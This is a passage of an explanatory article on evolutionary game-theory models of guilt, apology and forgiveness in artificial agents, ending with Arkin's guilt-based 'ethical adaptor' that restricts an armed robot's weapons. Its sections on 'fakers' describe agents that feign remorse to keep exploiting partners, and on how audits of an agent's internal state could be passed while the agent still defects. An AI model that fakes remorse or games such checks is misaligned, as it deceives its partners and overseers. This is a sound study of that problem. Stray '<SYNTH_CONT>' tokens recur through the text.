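In the second version, agents have social guilt, which arises only if the partner behaved well or also shows guilt for its own wrongs. A repentant defector that meets an unemotional one now feels no guilt and keeps defecting, so both finish with zero. Two repentant defectors still recognise each other's guilt after the first round and cooperate for the remaining nine rounds.

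Pereira and colleagues defend social guilt as common sense. They argue that feeling guilty about harming someone makes sense only if that person isn't trying to harm you too, and they give war as an example. But many norms also protect people who break them. A ban on stealing normally covers stealing from thieves, yet an agent with social guilt would rob an unrepentant thief without guilt. In a population of unemotional defectors, such an agent behaves exactly as they do.

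The rule could also leave two agents that have just exploited each other waiting forever, because each feels guilty only after its partner has shown guilt. The payoffs hold only if both show guilt after the first round. A programmer would have to add a way for this to happen, perhaps by letting agents signal that they will repent if the other does.

To find out when social guilt can win, Pereira and colleagues use risk-dominance. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if a single A is likelier to take over a population of B than the reverse. In a large population, this is true when:

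A's payoff against A + A's payoff against B > B's payoff against A + B's payoff against B

This amounts to asking which strategy earns more when half the population follows each. Let b be the benefit a cooperator gives its partner, c the cost to the cooperator, and Ω the number of rounds. In the running example, b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation earns each agent b − c = 1.

Two repentant defectors earn nothing in the first round, pay γ and then earn b − c in each of the remaining Ω − 1 rounds. Every match that involves an unemotional defector ends at zero. Repentant defectors are therefore risk-dominant over unemotional ones if:

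(Ω − 1)(b − c) − γ > 0, which means γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

Guilt must cost less than the cooperation it makes possible. With ten rounds, the limit is 9.

The harder opponent is the unreformed defector, which pays the guilt cost in every round and keeps defecting. Because it visibly suffers, the repentant agent feels guilty too and cooperates with it. The repentant agent reacts to its partner's guilt and never checks whether the partner has reformed. These are the ten-round totals for the two guilt costs:

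| Match | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repentant against repentant | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Repentant against unreformed | −9.5 | −10.1 |
| **Repentant, sum** | **−1.0** | **−2.2** |
| Unreformed against repentant | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Unreformed against unreformed | −5.0 | −11.0 |
| **Unreformed, sum** | **8.0** | **−4.0** |

When γ = 0.5, the unreformed defectors win easily. When γ = 1.1, the repentant ones win, but only because they lose less by cooperating than they would from guilt. In each round after the first, an agent that reforms avoids the guilt penalty γ and gives up c to cooperate, whoever its partner is. With γ = 1.1 and c = 1, reforming therefore gains it 0.1 per round, or 0.9 over nine rounds. This raises its total payoff from 7.0 to 7.9 against a repentant partner and from −11.0 to −10.1 against an unreformed one. Repentant defectors are therefore risk-dominant over unreformed ones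 if γ > c.

Putting the two results together gives the condition for social guilt to hold its own against both kinds of defector:

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

In the example, the guilt cost has to be between 1 and 9. The range grows when cooperation produces a larger benefit or the partners play for longer, because they then have more to gain from getting past the first defection.

### Why guilt is common only in part of that range

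Risk-dominance compares two strategies at a time. In the full population, a strategy can beat every kind of defector and still be rare, because a third strategy displaces it. These are the shares of time the population spends in each state in the second version of the model:

| Guilt cost (γ) | Repentant defectors | Unemotional defectors | Unreformed defectors | Both kinds of cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
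| 0.5 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 67% | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.5, unreformed defectors replace repentant ones, but unemotional defectors then replace them, because they defect as often and lose nothing to guilt. Repentant agents can then replace the unemotional ones, which restarts the cycle. The population spends most of its time in the unemotional state because it leaves that state slowly.

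With a guilt penalty of 1.1, a single repentant defector takes over a population of unemotional defectors about 7% of the time, seven times as often as it would by chance. It loses nothing against defectors and does well against its own kind. At this penalty, agents cooperate in about 64% of all rounds. This is slightly lower than the combined share of repentant and cooperative agents because repentant agents defect in the first of the ten rounds.

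Unconditional cooperators, which never do wrong, hold guilt-prone agents back. If one joins a population of repentant defectors, it loses 1 point in the first round, when its partner exploits it, and earns 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 8. Two repentant defectors playing each other earn 7.9 each, 0.1 less than the cooperator over the ten rounds. In general, the cooperator's lead per round is (γ − c)/Ω.

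At a guilt cost of 1.1, this lead is tiny, and each kind of cooperator takes over only 1.6% of the time. At 1.5, the lead is five times as large. Once cooperators have taken over, nobody punishes defectors or refuses to cooperate with them, so a single unemotional defector takes over 63% of the time. A higher guilt cost therefore makes cooperators replace guilty agents faster, which allows defectors to return sooner.

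This is why repentant defectors are risk-dominant over defectors for guilt costs between 1 and 9, but are the most frequent strategy only between about 1.0 and 1.5. Pereira and colleagues found that the best guilt cost is only slightly above the cost of cooperating. It rises a little in longer games and, once b is at least 1.5 times c, hardly depends on how valuable cooperation is. A designer who wanted such agents to persist would have to set the guilt cost fairly precisely, because unreformed defectors exploit them if it is a little too low, and they give way to cooperators and then to defectors if it is much too high.

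### Higher thresholds

Pereira and colleagues then raise the threshold, so that an agent can do several wrongs before it has to act. With a threshold of G, a repentant defector defects for the first G + 1 rounds, pays γ once and cooperates in the rounds that remain. At G = 3, it defects four times and cooperates six times. The condition becomes:

c < γ < (Ω − G − 1)(b − c)

At G = 3, the upper limit falls from 9 to 6 because only six rounds are left in which to recover the guilt cost. At G = 8, only one round is left, and no guilt cost satisfies the condition.

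Pereira and colleagues found that repentant defectors reached a high frequency over a wide range of intermediate thresholds, so the agents most sensitive to guilt do not necessarily do best. An agent with a higher threshold exploits unconditional cooperators more often before it reforms, which removes the cooperators' advantage. The cooperators' lead per round is (γ − (G + 1)c)/Ω. With γ = 1.1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 turns their lead of 0.01 into a deficit of 0.09.

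A population of only these slightly less sensitive agents would cooperate in 80% of rounds, compared with 64% at a threshold of zero, because it would keep out the cooperators who let defectors back in. Raising the threshold further mostly wastes rounds, so the best threshold is the lowest one that brings repentant defectors close to their highest frequency. Pereira and colleagues tested one threshold at a time and left populations with mixed thresholds for future work.

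### Paying to watch the partner

Social guilt requires information about the partner, which agents in the 2017 model had at no cost. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) adds a social cost, γₛ, which an agent with social guilt incurs to observe its partner's guilt or to signal its own. Non-social guilt has a lower total cost because it requires only self-awareness.

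The model includes both kinds of guilt in the same population, with six strategies. Two are the unemotional cooperator and the unemotional defector. The other four are repentant and unreformed defectors, each with either social or non-social guilt. The model omits emotional cooperators because they would again be identical to unemotional ones.

A repentant agent with social guilt pays γₛ once when it meets another repentant agent. When it meets an unemotional defector, it pays γₛ in every round, since it keeps checking a partner that never shows guilt. To be risk-dominant over all the unemotional and unreformed defectors, it needs:

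c + γₛ/(Ω − 1) < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c) − (Ω + 1)γₛ

(The payoff table printed in the journal doesn't yield the conditions that the paper states, apparently because of misprints, but the table in the earlier draft, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), does.) With ten rounds and c = 1, the guilt cost must lie in these ranges:

| Social cost (γₛ) | Guilt cost if b = 2 | Guilt cost if b = 4 |
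|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 to 7.9 | 1.01 to 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 to 3.5 | 1.06 to 21.5 |
| 1 | None | 1.11 to 16 |

The social cost mainly lowers the upper limit, because agents lose so many points by watching defectors. If b = 2, no guilt cost satisfies the condition once the social cost exceeds about 0.72 points. Social guilt is therefore viable in this population only if partners' remorse is fairly easy to see.

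Any social cost above zero also gives non-social guilt an advantage in a population where everyone repents. Agents with non-social guilt get the same cooperation as agents with social guilt, without the social cost of checking their partners. Non-social guilt therefore spreads, and the population loses the checking that protected it from unemotional defectors, who can then exploit it and take over. Agents with social guilt can then replace the defectors, provided the condition above is met, and the cycle repeats.

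Cimpeanu and colleagues first studied this question in a well-mixed population of 100 agents, where every agent interacts with every other. Social guilt did well when the social cost was low, and was most common when the guilt cost was close to the cost of cooperating. Non-social guilt did not become established in any setting they tried. It could beat social guilt but always lost to unemotional defectors.

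### Neighbours

People and machines rarely deal with everyone in a population equally often. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which agents play with and copy only their neighbours. Each simulation started with the six strategies assigned at random in equal proportions and ran for a million steps. The results are averages over the last 100,000 steps.

The first kind of network is a square lattice in which 900 agents occupy a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges join, so each agent has four neighbours. With b = 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, repentant agents with social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8, a much wider range than in the well-mixed population. With b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs, and agents with social guilt dominated only when the guilt cost was high. Agents with non-social guilt survived in smaller numbers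 at intermediate guilt costs when the social cost was 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

The second kind is a scale-free network, in which most agents have few neighbours and a handful of hubs have many. The network grows one agent at a time, and each new agent is more likely to connect to agents that already have many connections. Cimpeanu and colleagues used ten of these networks, each with 1,000 agents who had four neighbours on average, and ran the simulation 20 times on each network.

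With b = 2, the outcome was similar to that on the lattice, with slightly less cooperation when the social cost was 0.5. With b = 4, cooperation was higher than on the lattice across a wide range of costs. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the increase to non-social guilt, which became abundant in all the settings they tested.

Neighbourhoods help because agents that copy one another end up in clusters. The effect is easiest to see on the lattice. Suppose b = 4 and γ = 1, and consider only repentant agents with non-social guilt and unemotional defectors. These are their average payoffs per round:

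| | Against a repentant agent | Against an unemotional defector |
|---|---|---|
| Repentant agent | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Unemotional defector | 3.6 | 0 |

In a well-mixed population, a defector earns 3.6 points per round against a guilt-prone agent and 0 against another defector, while a guilt-prone agent earns 2.6 and −1.0 against the same opponents. The defector is therefore 1 point ahead however common each strategy is, so defectors outcompete guilt-prone agents.

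Now suppose the two strategies occupy neighbouring regions of the lattice, separated by a straight boundary. A repentant agent on the boundary has three repentant neighbours and one defector, so its four games give it 3 × 2.6 − 1.0 = 6.8. The defector across the boundary has one repentant neighbour and three defectors, so it gets 3.6. If the defector compares itself with the repentant agent, it copies that agent's strategy 96% of the time. The repentant agent does badly against the defector but earns more overall because its other three neighbours are repentant.

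With b = 2, the same calculation gives 1.4 points to the repentant agent and 1.8 to the defector, so a straight boundary doesn't protect the repentant agent. Even with b = 4, a lone defector in the middle of a repentant cluster gets 14.4 points from its four victims. Its neighbours copy it until they are all defectors and it has nobody left to exploit. Clustering therefore lets non-social guilt survive but doesn't necessarily drive defectors out.

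In the simulations, cooperators and agents with social guilt also help non-social agents by sharing clusters with them and keeping defectors away. On a scale-free network, clusters can form around the hubs. An agent's score is the total from all its games, so a hub surrounded by cooperative neighbours scores highly, and its neighbours are likely to copy it.

However, networks can also sustain cooperation without guilt, by protecting unconditional cooperators in the same way. The cooperators that dominated the lattice at b = 4 had no guilt. For scale-free networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues show how much cooperation the network achieves by itself, and guilt can account only for cooperation above that level. A robot fleet arranged in stable neighbourhoods might cooperate well enough without guilt.

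The starting conditions on the networks also favour guilt. A new strategy begins with a single agent in the well-mixed analysis, but on the networks a third of the agents start as repentant and another sixth as unconditional cooperators, so many repentant agents have cooperative neighbours from the start. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe random changes of strategy only for the well-mixed population. If the networks had none, a strategy that died out could never return, and a population of cooperators would never face another defector. These choices, rather than the network, may therefore explain some of the difference between the well-mixed and networked results.

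### How much of this is guilt?

Agents in both versions of the 2017 model have the same guilt cost and reform in the same way, and the versions differ only in whether guilt depends on the partner. Guilt disappears at every cost tested when it doesn't depend on the partner, but when it does, repentant agents dominate the population 67% of the time at a guilt cost of 1.1. In a well-mixed population, guilt therefore has to depend on the partner to survive.

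The opposite test would be to keep the reaction and take away the guilt. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move. Neither paper includes it, but the payoffs are easy to work out. These are ten-round totals with b = 2 and a guilt cost of 1.1, on the assumption that the repentant agent accepts tit-for-tat's single act of retaliation and continues to cooperate:

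| | Against unemotional defector | Against repentant agent (social guilt) | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional defector | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Repentant agent (social guilt) | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 9 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over the unemotional defector because its payoffs against the two strategies sum to 10 − 1 = 9 points, while the defector's sum to 2 + 0 = 2. The general condition is Ω(b − c) > b + c, which here means 10 > 3. Tit-for-tat also earns more than the repentant agent, whether its partner is repentant or another tit-for-tat player, because it never defects first and never loses points to remorse. It is also much harder to fool. Against an unreformed defector that keeps showing guilt, tit-for-tat loses 1 point and then stops cooperating, while the repentant agent loses 10.1.

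Social guilt has one advantage over tit-for-tat. A lone repentant agent loses nothing to the defectors around it, while a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 point to each. Under the same imitation rule, a single repentant agent takes over a population of unemotional defectors 7% of the time, compared with only about 2% for a single tit-for-tat player. But this advantage depends on the agent being able to observe others without losing points. At a social cost of 0.1 per round, it loses 1 point by watching a defector for ten rounds, the same as tit-for-tat loses, and its chance of taking over also falls to about 2%.

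Guilt gives agents a way out of mutual defection. Two agents that open by defecting and then copy each other will defect until the game ends. Two repentant agents also open by defecting, but each sees that guilt is lowering the other's payoff and takes this as a sign that the other will cooperate. The sign is credible because an agent whose guilt lowers its payoff by more than c each time it defects does better by switching to cooperation. The agent's reaction to its partner provides most of its protection against exploitation, while guilt helps it find others that are willing to stop defecting.

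This ability would be most useful where agents go wrong by accident, and neither model includes accidents. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they can end up taking turns to retaliate, which earns them half a point per round each instead of 1. An agent with guilt could apologise once and return to cooperation. But accidents could also harm guilt-prone agents, who would pay for wrongs they never intended and might misread their partners' remorse. Both models therefore leave out the situation in which guilt has the best chance of beating tit-for-tat. (Other evolutionary models do let agents err and apologise.)

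Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne who has also used game theory to study guilt, was not involved in the 2025 paper. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, she cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a single simulation, because simulations build in many assumptions. She values the paper for exploring where guilt can and can't last. O’Connor similarly recommends using such models to establish conditional claims, of the form "if this is the case, guilt can benefit the individual".

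Rosenstock's other doubt is about the guilt cost, γ. In the simulations, an agent can't avoid this deduction and its partner can check it. She asks what, apart from actual money, would count as a verifiable cost for a real AI system, and points out that a chatbot can apologise practically for free. In the model, such an apology has a γ close to zero, well below the cost of cooperating. In this range, agents that apologise and keep defecting do better than those that reform.

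## What stops an agent from faking guilt?

People and agents often forgive a partner that shows guilt and cooperate with it again. This gives an agent with no intention of reforming a reason to show guilt too. It can exploit its partner, apologise to regain trust, and then exploit the partner again. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* calls such agents fakers. The more fakers there are, the less reliably an apology predicts how the apologiser will behave, until nobody has a reason to accept one.

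### Honest signals and costly ones

One answer, from Robert Frank, is that moral emotions are hard to fake. People can't blush at will, for example, so a blush is better evidence of remorse than the words "I'm sorry". If guilt were always this visible, people could trust a guilty partner without demanding anything more. O'Connor doubts that it is, because guilt lacks the characteristic facial expressions and postures of joy, fear and anger, so people can fake it at least some of the time.

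Another answer is that an apology has to involve a sacrifice. In O'Connor's example, Bob makes cupcakes for Allison in return for one cupcake a day. One Friday he steals an extra one, and to keep his job he offers to clean the whole factory. The cleaning wouldn't be worth it for one more cupcake if he planned to steal again the next day, but it is worth it if he plans to stay honest and collect a cupcake every day for years. The same sacrifice therefore deters a faker but not an honest apologiser, who gains much more from being forgiven.

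O'Connor also combines the two answers. If Allison can tell to some extent whether Bob is really sorry, she can accept an apology that takes less effort, such as Bob cleaning one floor.

### A model with mistakes and fakers

Rosenstock and O'Connor modeled this idea in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each round, they play another with probability *n*. In the main simulations *n* is 0.95, which gives 20 rounds on average. In 1% of cases, an agent that means to cooperate defects by mistake, or the reverse.

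Mistakes are a serious problem for an agent that retaliates. A "grim trigger" cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. One accidental defection can therefore end cooperation between two grim triggers. With these settings, they average about 35 points each. A guilt-prone agent plays the same way but apologises when it defects by accident and forgives a partner that apologises. If agents lose no points by apologising, two guilt-prone agents average 39.8 points each, close to the 40 they would get without mistakes.

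Fakers defect in every round and apologise each time. A guilt-prone agent's apology always convinces its partner, but a faker's apology does so only with probability *p*. Once a faker's apology fails, a guilt-prone partner never trusts the faker again.

A faker that is still trusted gets 3 points in a round, where mutual cooperation would have given it 2. Once it has lost its partner's trust it gets only 1. If apologies are free, faking therefore pays when the faker keeps its partner's trust for more than half of the rounds. With an apology cost of γ, the payoffs in the appendix to *When It’s Good to Feel Bad* imply that a guilt-prone population can keep fakers out if:

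γ > 2S − 1, where S = (1 − n) / (1 − n(a + p − ap))

Here *a* is the chance of a mistake and S is the share of rounds in which the partner still trusts the faker. For 20 rounds and a 1% error rate, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a faked apology works (p) | Share of rounds in which the faker is trusted (S) | Apology cost needed to keep fakers out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | None |
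| 0.95 | 52% | 0.03 |
| 0.98 | 73% | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

In the row where a faked apology works 95% of the time, a faker among guilt-prone agents averages 40.4 points if apologies carry no penalty, slightly more than the 39.8 that guilt-prone agents get from one another. If an agent loses 0.1 points for each apology, the faker's average drops to 38.4, because it defects in almost every round and apologises 19.8 times per game on average. A guilt-prone agent apologises only for accidents, about once in every five games, so it loses just 0.02 points per game on average and now scores more than the faker.

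The last row describes fakes that nobody can detect. With each apology, an agent then has to lose more than the 1 point it gains by defecting once. The same limit applied to unreformed defectors in Pereira and colleagues' model.

### The best price for an apology

The formula applies to a population that is already guilt-prone. A population of defectors is stable too, so a few guilt-prone agents can't take it over, and guilt may never become common. Fakers never last, because defectors that don't apologise replace them, as in Pereira and colleagues' model.

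Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from random mixtures of unconditional cooperators, defectors, fakers and guilt-prone agents. The more successful strategies spread until nearly every agent was either guilt-prone or a defector. Of the apology costs tried, guilt-prone agents prevailed most often at 0.4 when faked apologies worked 95% of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When faked apologies worked less often than that, any cost made guilt-prone agents less likely to prevail, because it penalised honest agents without doing much more to deter fakers.

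The payoffs may exaggerate this drawback. The strategy is described as apologising for accidents, but the payoff formulas also deduct the cost of an apology whenever a guilt-prone agent retaliates. Against a permanent defector, with an apology cost of 0.4, the agent loses about 7.5 points to apologies over 20 rounds. A programmer could leave out apologies for justified retaliation, and guilt might then remain viable at a higher apology cost.

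Rosenstock and O'Connor also tried making apologies more demanding for fakers than for honest agents, as a victim might by asking more of someone who doesn't seem sorry. Guilt prevailed more often as the demands on fakers rose. With mistakes this rare, those demands account for nearly all of the deterrence, so an honest agent's apology could require almost nothing.

Cooperation can also survive accidents without apologies. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* mentions agents that retaliate only after two defections, and others that sometimes forgive without an apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor wanted to explain how guilt could have evolved in people, so they only needed to show that guilt is one workable solution. An engineer would also want to know whether it works better than the others.

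### Apologies backed by an agreement

*Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) compares apology with some of those alternatives. Its agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section for ten rounds on average, with a 5% chance of a mistake in each move. An agent apologises by giving the victim γ points, so the apology compensates for the harm as well as signalling remorse.

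Before the first round, an apologising agent gives up 1 point to arrange an agreement. If its partner accepts, either agent must give up γ points after defecting while the other cooperates. An agent that refuses ends the relationship and owes its victim a larger penalty. If the partner rejects the agreement, they don't play and neither gets anything.

Ordinary defectors reject the agreement. Two other kinds of defector accept it and then break it. One kind refuses to apologise and has to pay the penalty. The other pays for an apology after every defection, like Rosenstock and O'Connor's fakers. For apologising agents to be risk-dominant over these repeat apologisers, they need:

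γ > c + 3ε(1 − ω) / (4(1 − 2α))

Here c is the cost of cooperating, ε is the cost of arranging the agreement, ω is the chance of another round and α is the chance of a mistake. With c = 1, ε = 1, ω = 0.9 and α = 0.05, γ has to exceed about 1.08, again slightly more than an agent saves by defecting once.

Han and colleagues set γ to 2 and the penalty to 2.5. The population then consisted of apologising agents 75% of the time, compared with 23% without agreements, when the most common strategy, at 48%, was to defect and refuse to apologise.

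These figures probably overstate how much agreements matter. By the rules as described, an agent that refuses to apologise gets 2 points once and then nothing, because the relationship is over. That would average about 0.2 points per round. But the published payoff formula gives it about 1.05 points per round when there is no penalty, more than two apologising agents earn together. A payoff this high fits a victim that returns to cooperation every other round. If victims really did walk away, apology without an agreement should do considerably better. (Han and colleagues state that their results still hold if both sides defect for good after a broken agreement.)

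Agreements also made the best cost for an apology much higher, and it kept rising as cooperation became more valuable. Without agreements, the best cost levelled off, and beyond that point apologising agents became less common. Han and colleagues conclude that commitments make apologies more sincere, meaning more costly.

Han and colleagues then added three strategies: tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move if it did well and otherwise changes. Agents with both apologies and agreements were the most common at error rates of up to 20%. When these agents were removed, defectors took over. This is better evidence for apology than a comparison with grim triggers, because two of the added strategies can recover from mistakes without apologising. However, only the apologising agents could propose agreements, so part of their advantage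 may come from the agreements alone.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2015), in *Apology and Forgiveness Evolve to Resolve Failures in Cooperative Agreements*, studied what happens after someone breaks an agreement, and found that revenge, apology and forgiveness could all evolve and together helped to maintain cooperation. Lenaerts, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*, summarise these results and emphasise that the three behaviours emerged without anyone imposing them. Because revenge was one of the three, the results aren't evidence that apology can work where nobody retaliates.

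### Does guilt need empathy?

Rosenstock and O'Connor model guilt-prone agents that both apologise and forgive, but admit that their model doesn't explain how one agent came to have both habits. An agent that apologised to partners who never forgave would lose points for nothing, and an agent that forgave without being sorry itself could still be exploited by agents that fake guilt.

Ramsey and Deem, in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* (2022), object more generally to earlier explanations of guilt, including Frank's. Those explanations concentrate on how the prospect of guilt keeps people from doing wrong, but don't explain why it would be useful to feel bad once the wrong has been done. Ramsey and Deem's own explanation gives a central role to empathy and to what people do after a wrong.

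Models of costly apology give a reason for guilt after the act, since apologising restores a valuable partnership. But they assume agents that already respond to having wronged someone. Empathy could supply that response, because a person who shares some of the victim's distress has a reason to relieve it. Empathy might also explain forgiveness, if the victim can sense that the wrongdoer is distressed too.

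One reply to Ramsey and Deem is that their account could apply equally to shame. On this view, empathy may matter more for the evolution of shame than of guilt, and guilt may not be an adaptation at all. The dispute is about human history, so it doesn't settle what an artificial agent needs. A program can apologise after every accidental defection without representing how its partner feels.

Empathy would be more useful where wrongs differ in size. An agent that estimates its victim's loss can offer the right amount of compensation, much as Nguyen and colleagues' agents estimate what their partner expected. But an accurate estimate doesn't make the agent care about the loss, and a faker could use the same estimate to offer the smallest apology the victim will accept. Empathy can protect against faking only if the victim's loss counts against the agent's own payoff.

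### What could replace a blush in software?

None of these researchers says what would make guilt credible in a program, but their models suggest that a substitute for blushing would have to make fakes either less likely to succeed or more expensive. Three candidates are code that others can inspect, an internal state that an auditor can check, and a bond, which is money that an agent deposits in advance and loses if it misbehaves.

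If an agent publishes its code, a partner can check that guilt leads it to cooperate. Code reveals more than a facial expression, because it shows what the agent will do as well as what state it is in. But the partner also needs proof that the agent is running the published code, and a learned strategy may still be impossible to interpret. Publishing the code also puts a forgiving agent at a disadvantage, because a faker can read exactly how often it will forgive.

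An auditor could check an agent's guilt counter from time to time and certify the result. But an agent whose counter rises when it defects would pass this check even if it kept defecting. The auditor would also have to test whether a higher counter changes what the agent does next, for example by running a copy of the agent in test situations.

Under Rosenstock and O'Connor's payoffs, if apologies are free, an audit must have a better than roughly 1/(Ω − 1) chance of exposing each fake, where Ω is the average number of rounds in a partnership. That is about 5% for 20 rounds and 25% for five. With two rounds, even perfect detection would barely be enough. Occasional audits might therefore suffice for robots that work together every day, but not for trading programs that interact once or twice.

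This calculation assumes that a faker never regains its victim's trust. But a program may be able to return under a new name, which a person can't easily do. The audit would then have to identify the agent reliably as well as check its state.

A bond avoids some of these problems because it works even if nobody can see inside the agent. The penalty in Han and colleagues' agreements is similar, since both agents accept it before they play. Fakers could also lose their bonds more often than honest agents. Suppose an agent loses its bond only if it defects again within ten rounds of an apology. An honest agent with a 1% error rate would lose the bond after about one accident in ten, while a faker would lose it almost every time.

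Somebody has to hold the bond money and decide whether the agent defected. In a simple game the moves are on record, but in a warehouse two robots may give conflicting reports of which one blocked the aisle. The bond also has to be something the agent or its owner would otherwise keep. Subtracting points from an internal score doesn't qualify if the agent's designer can add them back.

### How people respond to guilty machines

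Apologies can be effective between people. Han and colleagues cite evidence that customers are more likely to stay with a company that apologises for its mistakes, and that apologies after medical errors lead to fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Designers have also added apologies to online markets and other interactive systems, hoping to make users more cooperative. A machine's apology is less useful if people don't respond to it as they would to a person's.

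In an experiment by the computer scientist Celso de Melo, participants played an iterated prisoner's dilemma for money against counterparts with expressive faces. Some counterparts smiled after both sides had cooperated, which suggested that they wanted to cooperate. Others smiled after exploiting the participant. People cooperated more with the first kind, but they trusted and cooperated with a human more than with an agent that displayed the same emotions. The experiment covered emotional displays in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of expressing guilt alone.

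The Next Web (2021) reported that in experiments by Jurgis Karpus, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, participants expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans but exploited them more than humans. The gap therefore doesn't seem to arise because people expect machines to be selfish. Bahrami's explanation was that people are comfortable letting a machine down.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested this with single and repeated games. The artificial agent acted on behalf of a person, so exploiting it also meant exploiting that person. In single games, people cooperated with it as often as with other humans. In repeated games, they cooperated less. Participants also reported what they expected their partner to do. Defecting against a partner they expected to cooperate was more common when that partner was artificial.

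The repeated games are more relevant to guilt, since an apology is useful only if there is a next round. If an artificial agent shows honest remorse and promises to cooperate, people may believe it and take advantage of it. None of these experiments tested this with an agent that apologised, but the possibility is a reason to build agents that stop cooperating with someone who repeatedly exploits them.

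A person can also fake remorse towards a machine. Typing "sorry" to a delivery robot takes almost no effort, and most robots would be worse than a person at judging whether the apology is sincere. A robot that forgives people therefore faces the same problem as the guilt-prone agents in the models, and it may need to ask for an action as well as an apology, such as moving out of its way.

People's guilt gives artificial agents some protection from exploitation, but how much seems to depend on where those people live. In an experiment in the United States and Japan, American participants cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either.

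## What would guilt look like in a robot or a swarm?

Most of the simulated agents described so far get information about their own actions and their partner's losses directly from the game. A physical robot would have to infer it from its sensors and from messages. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a component that does this for an armed robot and uses the resulting guilt to limit what the robot can do next. The US Army funded the work, but Arkin and Ulam expected the method to be useful elsewhere, such as in caring for elderly people.

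### The ethical adaptor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes how the adaptor works alongside an ethical governor, which checks each use of force in advance against the laws of war and the mission's rules. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a zone where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because it counts the cemetery as a protected cultural landmark. If the rules permit an attack, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that will probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

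The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. It stores guilt as a number, which operators and other friendly personnel can raise by criticising the robot. The robot can also raise the number itself after an attack:

1. Before the robot fires, the governor predicts the harm to civilians, friendly forces and civilian buildings.
2. Afterwards, the robot estimates the actual harm from its sensors, reports from people on the ground and any other intelligence.
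3. For each kind of harm, it subtracts the prediction from the actual figure. If the difference exceeds a set tolerance, guilt rises.

With a tolerance of zero, a single unexpected civilian casualty is enough. The amount of guilt added is:

a × (β − θ)

Here β is how strongly the situation induces guilt, a weighted sum of different kinds of harm plus a term that operators can set. The threshold θ, which is subtracted from β, is fixed for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions.

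The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck (2003), who used it to calculate how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The adaptor treats the result as an amount of guilt instead of converting it into a probability. Evidence that the original model fits people well would therefore not validate the adaptor's numbers.

The adaptor groups the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and gives each class its own guilt limit. The most destructive class has the lowest limit, so the robot loses those weapons first. When guilt reaches a maximum, the robot loses all its weapons but can still do other work, such as reconnaissance.

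Nothing the robot does in the field can lower its guilt, because Arkin and colleagues wanted it to become steadily less destructive when outcomes are uncertain. If guilt faded with time, the robot could regain its heaviest weapons before anyone had found out why the last attack went wrong. The weapon restrictions last until people review the mission, unless an operator overrides them and accepts responsibility.

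### Two attacks in simulation

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor in a simulation of an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The maximum guilt was 100, and the mission was of medium importance, which set the value of a to 0.75. They chose all the values arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism worked.

The helicopter first bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that two civilians have died, and the helicopter detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The adaptor calculates the guilt as follows:

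| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| **Total** | | | **77** |

Guilt is now 77 × 0.75 = 57.75, which is over the limit for bombs, so the helicopter can no longer use them. (A real program would have to handle the infinite weight separately, since standard computer arithmetic doesn't treat zero times infinity as zero.) In the second zone it has to use missiles, and again causes more civilian casualties than it predicted. Guilt reaches 100, which means the second attack added at least 42.25 points, and the helicopter can no longer use any of its weapons.

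Of the 77 points, 75 come from harm beyond what the target's importance allowed, and only 2 from the deaths themselves. The figure of 1 for excess casualties is a rough level of misjudgment, although the term is defined as a number of people. If the adaptor had counted both deaths as excess, the first attack would have produced 95.25 points, almost enough to disarm the helicopter at once.

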